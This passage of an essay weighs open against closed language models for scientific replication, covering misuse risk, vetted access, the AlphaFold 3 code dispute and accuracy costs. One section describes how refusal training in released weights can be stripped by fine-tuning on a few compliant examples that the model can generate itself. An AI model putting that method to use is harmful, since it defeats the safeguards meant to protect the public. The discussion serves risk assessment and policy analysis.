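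The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from Spirling's co-authors. Palmer listed the replication study as under review in her 2025 curriculum vitae and was due to present it that October. Barrie (2025) pinned a post about the latest version to his Bluesky page, with the summary that current uses of language models in political science "*don't* meet basic standards of reproducibility". In November 2025 he passed on a student's question about how to choose a model for a given task, and said he was not sure he had good advice. Palmer also joined McLoughlin and colleagues in their 2026 appeal for open models in psychology. Spirling himself does not say in any of these sources whether better open models changed his mind.

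There is too little evidence to tell whether Spirling's view has changed. The evidence slightly favours an unchanged view, because "closest available option" compares existing tools and does not imply that Llama is all science needs. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report two reasons for the recommendation, that open-weight models vary least from run to run and that researchers can save a version and use it again. Neither has much to do with Llama becoming more capable. Better evidence would be his advice to a researcher choosing between Olmo 3, which comes with its training data, and a more accurate model from Meta or Google that does not.

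## Misuse risk and capability as objections

The safety objection to open weights is that anyone can download the model, including people who want help with a cyberattack. A separate objection is that the open model may be worse than the closed one, in which case researchers can repeat their measurements, but the measurements are poorer.

### Releasing weights to everyone

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The owner of a closed model can also filter what people send, watch for abuse, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. A company that publishes its weights gives up these controls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall every copy once the weights are public. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get it from someone who saved a copy.

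The main remaining protection is refusal training, which is easy to remove. Someone who has the weights can train the model a little further (fine-tune it) on examples where it complies with harmful requests. A small number of examples is enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), and an attacker can prompt the model to write them. This admission is notable because Z.AI, which co-developed the framework, publishes open-weight models. Few people can run and fine-tune the largest models, because doing so takes expensive hardware and expertise. But one well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else.

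Supporters of open release reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what closed models and other tools already allow. On this basis, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) judged the added risk limited and opposed restrictions on developing open models, though it favoured regulating improper use.

Some developers now test how dangerous their open models could become if an attacker modified them. OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. It fine-tuned versions of them as an attacker might and reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is the right test because it measures what someone could turn the weights into, not just how the released model behaves. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that it is still hard to evaluate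 how robust safeguards are.

Marginal risk seems to me the right thing to assess, because withholding a model protects nobody if the same help is available elsewhere. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each raised the risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent, although each would look minor on its own. There are also few measurements of marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the added risk compared with closed models as unclear, and Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

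The answer therefore has to depend on the model. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing for releases that are more capable than the best closed models, and lighter measures for much less capable ones. A small Llama model used to label speeches belongs in the second group.

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this is ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Leaving the material out does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. A model doesn't need information about culturing pathogens to label speeches about health, so political scientists would lose almost nothing.

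### Vetted access as an alternative

The debate over misuse risk is about releasing models to the general public, but replication requires only a fixed model that other researchers can access and inspect, including years later. Publishing the weights is the simplest way to provide one. Another is to preserve the model and give researchers access after verifying their identities.

Tse and colleagues recommend arrangements of this kind for models of intermediate risk. Their example is GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners first evaluated in controlled settings. Access then widened, and the full weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. The vetted stage was temporary, however. Auditors mostly need a model before its release, whereas someone replicating a study may need it long after its owner has lost interest in it.

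How far vetted access would answer Spirling's four premises depends on whether researchers get a copy:

| Spirling's concern | Vetted use on the company's servers | A copy for each vetted researcher | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot inspect the model | Solved only if the company shows them more than text | Solved for those admitted | Solved |
| The company can change it | Solved only while the company keeps the old version | Solved | Solved |
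| Nobody outside knows the training texts | Solved only if the company also shows the data | Solved only if the company also shows the data | Solved only if the company also publishes the data |
| Science depends on a company's favour | Not solved | Not solved, since the company chooses who gets a copy | Solved for this model but not for the next |

Vetted access could reveal more about a model's training texts than open weights would, because a company that refuses to publish its data might let a few researchers search it under an agreement.

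Independence is much harder to secure, because the person most likely to find a mistake may be a critic whom the company has little reason to admit. A university or public archive, rather than the company, could hold the model and decide who uses it. But the company would still have to hand over the model, and later its successor.

Vetting can also fail to prevent misuse, because copies can spread beyond the people who were approved, as happened with the first LLaMA. The leak did not harm replication, but it defeated the purpose of vetting. Keeping the model on the company's servers prevents such leaks, but of the possible arrangements it helps replication least.

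The scientific case for open models conflicts with concerns about misuse only when a model is too dangerous to release publicly. For such models, a secure facility outside the company could meet most of the requirements for replication. Researchers can repeat a study that used Gemma 4 without such a facility, because anyone can download the model.

### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

Biologists had a similar argument over AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs. The model predicts the structures of proteins and how they interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. The complaint was the same one that political scientists make about GPT-5.5, although AlphaFold 3 is not a language model.

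*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. Outsiders could use a free web server for non-commercial work, but only for ten predictions a day. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that this left the community unable to verify the paper's claims. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The server did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. The developers had supplied pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, but Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning it into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

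*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, responded in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal considers many factors when it decides about code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She did not say that biosecurity had determined the decision on AlphaFold 3.

Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science who had signed the letter, gave good reasons in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source* to doubt that biosecurity was why the model was not released openly. DeepMind had given a commercial reason when Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, said the company wanted scientists to have access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson also pointed to AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model for studying rare genetic diseases. The company published the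 code for AlphaMissense but held back parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses, so other scientists could rebuild it with enough effort while bad actors could not copy it quickly. If biosecurity was the worry, he argued, *Nature* should have asked for the same arrangement for AlphaFold 3.

DeepMind's own assessment makes the biosecurity reason look even weaker. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), including Kohli, published *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* on the day of the launch. After consulting more than 50 experts, they concluded that the model "can be safely released". They assessed marginal risk by comparing the model with what was already available, including a public databank with protein structures from viruses and other pathogens, and found no material increase in risk.

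The note leaves some room for doubt because it accompanied the launch of a server, not a release of weights. The server blocked a small number of viral protein sequences, and nobody could enforce that block on a downloaded copy. But Griffin and colleagues present the blocking as an experiment for future, more powerful models, not as something that made AlphaFold 3 safe. On this evidence, the commercial reason was probably the main one.

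After more than 500 scientists had signed the letter, the developers promised on X to release the model for academic use within six months. They released it on 11 November 2024 (Isomorphic Labs, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*). Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. The weights were available only on request, and only to scientists with an academic affiliation (*Nature* news report, quoted in Human Progress, *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*). Goddard (2024) told a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco, that applicants had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval (*AlphaFold 3 source code released today*).

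This was vetted access in practice. It solved most of the replication problem for university biologists, but it didn't help company scientists who doubted the results, and the developers still decided who could check their work. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a more powerful successor, IsoDDE, and kept it proprietary. According to Scientific American, the 27-page technical report gives little idea of how to achieve similar results. Anyone who had relied on the next AlphaFold being available could not use it, which is the danger Spirling describes in his premise about corporate favour.

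Scientists had meanwhile built alternatives. Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* describes a fully open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, which a team led by two doctoral students and a researcher at MIT developed in four months. In 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of academic and industry partners, released OpenFold3 with its weights, training data and training code. The consortium reports that OpenFold3 is competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of prediction, though predicting how antibodies bind to their targets remains difficult.

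These projects are close to the academic collaboration that, according to ChemistryViews, Spirling called for in 2023. They also show how hard full independence is. The MIT team did not have enough processors and needed help from the US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics. Both projects could also compare their work with a published paper about AlphaFold 3, while anyone who tries to match IsoDDE will have much less information to work from.

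Once Boltz-1 was public, restricting the weights of AlphaFold 3 could prevent little biological misuse, because people could get similar predictions elsewhere.

### Whether a weaker model measures less accurately

Proteins have measurable structures, so biologists can see how far an open model falls short. The cost is less obvious when a model labels speeches, but it is possible to work out what lower accuracy does to a finding. Suppose a model finds a share *h* of the real health speeches and wrongly labels a share *f* of all the others as "health". If those shares are the same for women and men, then:

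measured gap between women and men = (*h* − *f*) × true gap

If 15 percent of women's speeches and 10 percent of men's are about health, the true gap is 5 points. A closed model that finds 95 percent of the health speeches and mislabels 2 percent of the others as health would measure a gap of 4.65 points. An open model that finds 80 percent and mislabels 5 percent would measure 3.75 points. These figures assume that each model's error rates are the same for women and men. Both models understate the gap, and the weaker one might miss a small gap altogether. A hand-labelled sample can correct for this, as in design-based supervised learning.

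At the start of 2026, the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones in general ability. The *International AI Safety Report* bases this estimate on an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks, and adds that the gap had narrowed since January 2025. A narrower gap weakens the capability objection but strengthens the misuse objection, because more capable open models are also more useful to attackers. The choice of an open model is easiest to defend when a researcher's task needs only a modest one.

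Some research tasks do seem to be like that. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, asked whether models could predict which published findings would fail to replicate. They used 14 behavioural studies that the Many Labs 2 project had repeated with human participants, of which nine replicated and five did not. Each model answered each study's questions 1,000 times as if it were a participant, and the researchers checked whether the original effect appeared in the answers.

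GPT-4o's best F1 score was 0.67. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, matched that score, and the smaller Mistral 7B reached 0.77. A third small open model, Qwen 2, scored 0.55.

The ranking is not very reliable, partly because some runs produced unusable answers, so each model's score covers only 10 or 11 studies. Judging from the underlying figures, Mistral recognised five of seven replicable studies and GPT-4o four of seven, so one study accounts for Mistral's lead. Labelling all 14 studies replicable would score 0.78, slightly better than either model, but would never flag a doubtful study. Mistral flagged three of the four studies in its set that failed to replicate. The experiment is fair evidence that GPT-4o had no clear advantage here, but much weaker evidence that any of these models does the job well.

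Low temperatures make labels more consistent and annotation studies easier to repeat, but Saynova and colleagues also found that they can distort simulated surveys. When a model simulates many respondents at a low temperature, it gives nearly the same answer every time, and the lack of variation inflates the estimated effects. The largest was 21.6, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2.0.

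Other researchers have chosen open models while expecting to lose some accuracy. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks medical papers for practices such as data sharing and conflict-of-interest declarations. They tested it against human readings of 303 articles. All three models they used were versions of Llama, run on their own machines to keep copyrighted articles away from outside companies and let others reproduce the results. This ruled out the most advanced models, and they thought larger closed models would plausibly do better on at least some items.

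The study did not test a closed model, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by using open ones. The results suggest the loss was small for several items. Moving from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one raised the F1 score for data sharing from 0.77 to 0.84 but lowered it for pre-registration from 0.83 to 0.67, and the larger model took 7.5 times as long. Some failures did not come from the model. The tool almost never found ORCID identifiers, the codes that distinguish researchers with similar names, probably because journals attach them to an icon and the text extractor missed them, in which case GPT-5.5 could not have found them in that text either.

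Vinatier and colleagues also found mistakes in the human labels. An expert checked 66 articles where the tool and the human readers disagreed about data sharing, and found that the human label was wrong in 21. Some of an open model's apparent errors may therefore come from mistakes in the labels used to score it.

Neither study compares the best open and closed models of late 2026. A researcher measuring something subtle, such as sarcasm in a debate, may still find a closed model clearly better. She would then have to choose between accuracy and access, and should report how much more accurate the closed model was.

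### Openness, ethics and law

Running Llama locally protected the articles that Vinatier and colleagues were studying, but it could not settle whether Meta had lawfully obtained the texts it used to train the model. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) criticises the belief that a generative model is ethical or legal simply because it is open. He argues that open models often facilitate unlawful conduct and environmental damage without reducing the power of the dominant companies, and that their developers invoke "democratization" and "innovation" to seek exemptions from regulation. He wants these developers to be subject to the same laws as everyone else.

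This is a serious objection to recommending open models as the ethical choice without saying more. Ai2 publishes the training data for Olmo 3, so a novelist can search it for her own books. Publishing the data makes any copyright infringement easier to discover, but the infringement is still illegal.

The argument from replication still holds, because it depends on whether other people can check a result, not on whether open models are ethical. Atkinson also proposes a narrow legal safe harbour for non-commercial scientific research that meets specific criteria. A university group that trains a model for annotation might qualify, but Meta would find it harder to argue that Llama does, even though political scientists use it for the same work.
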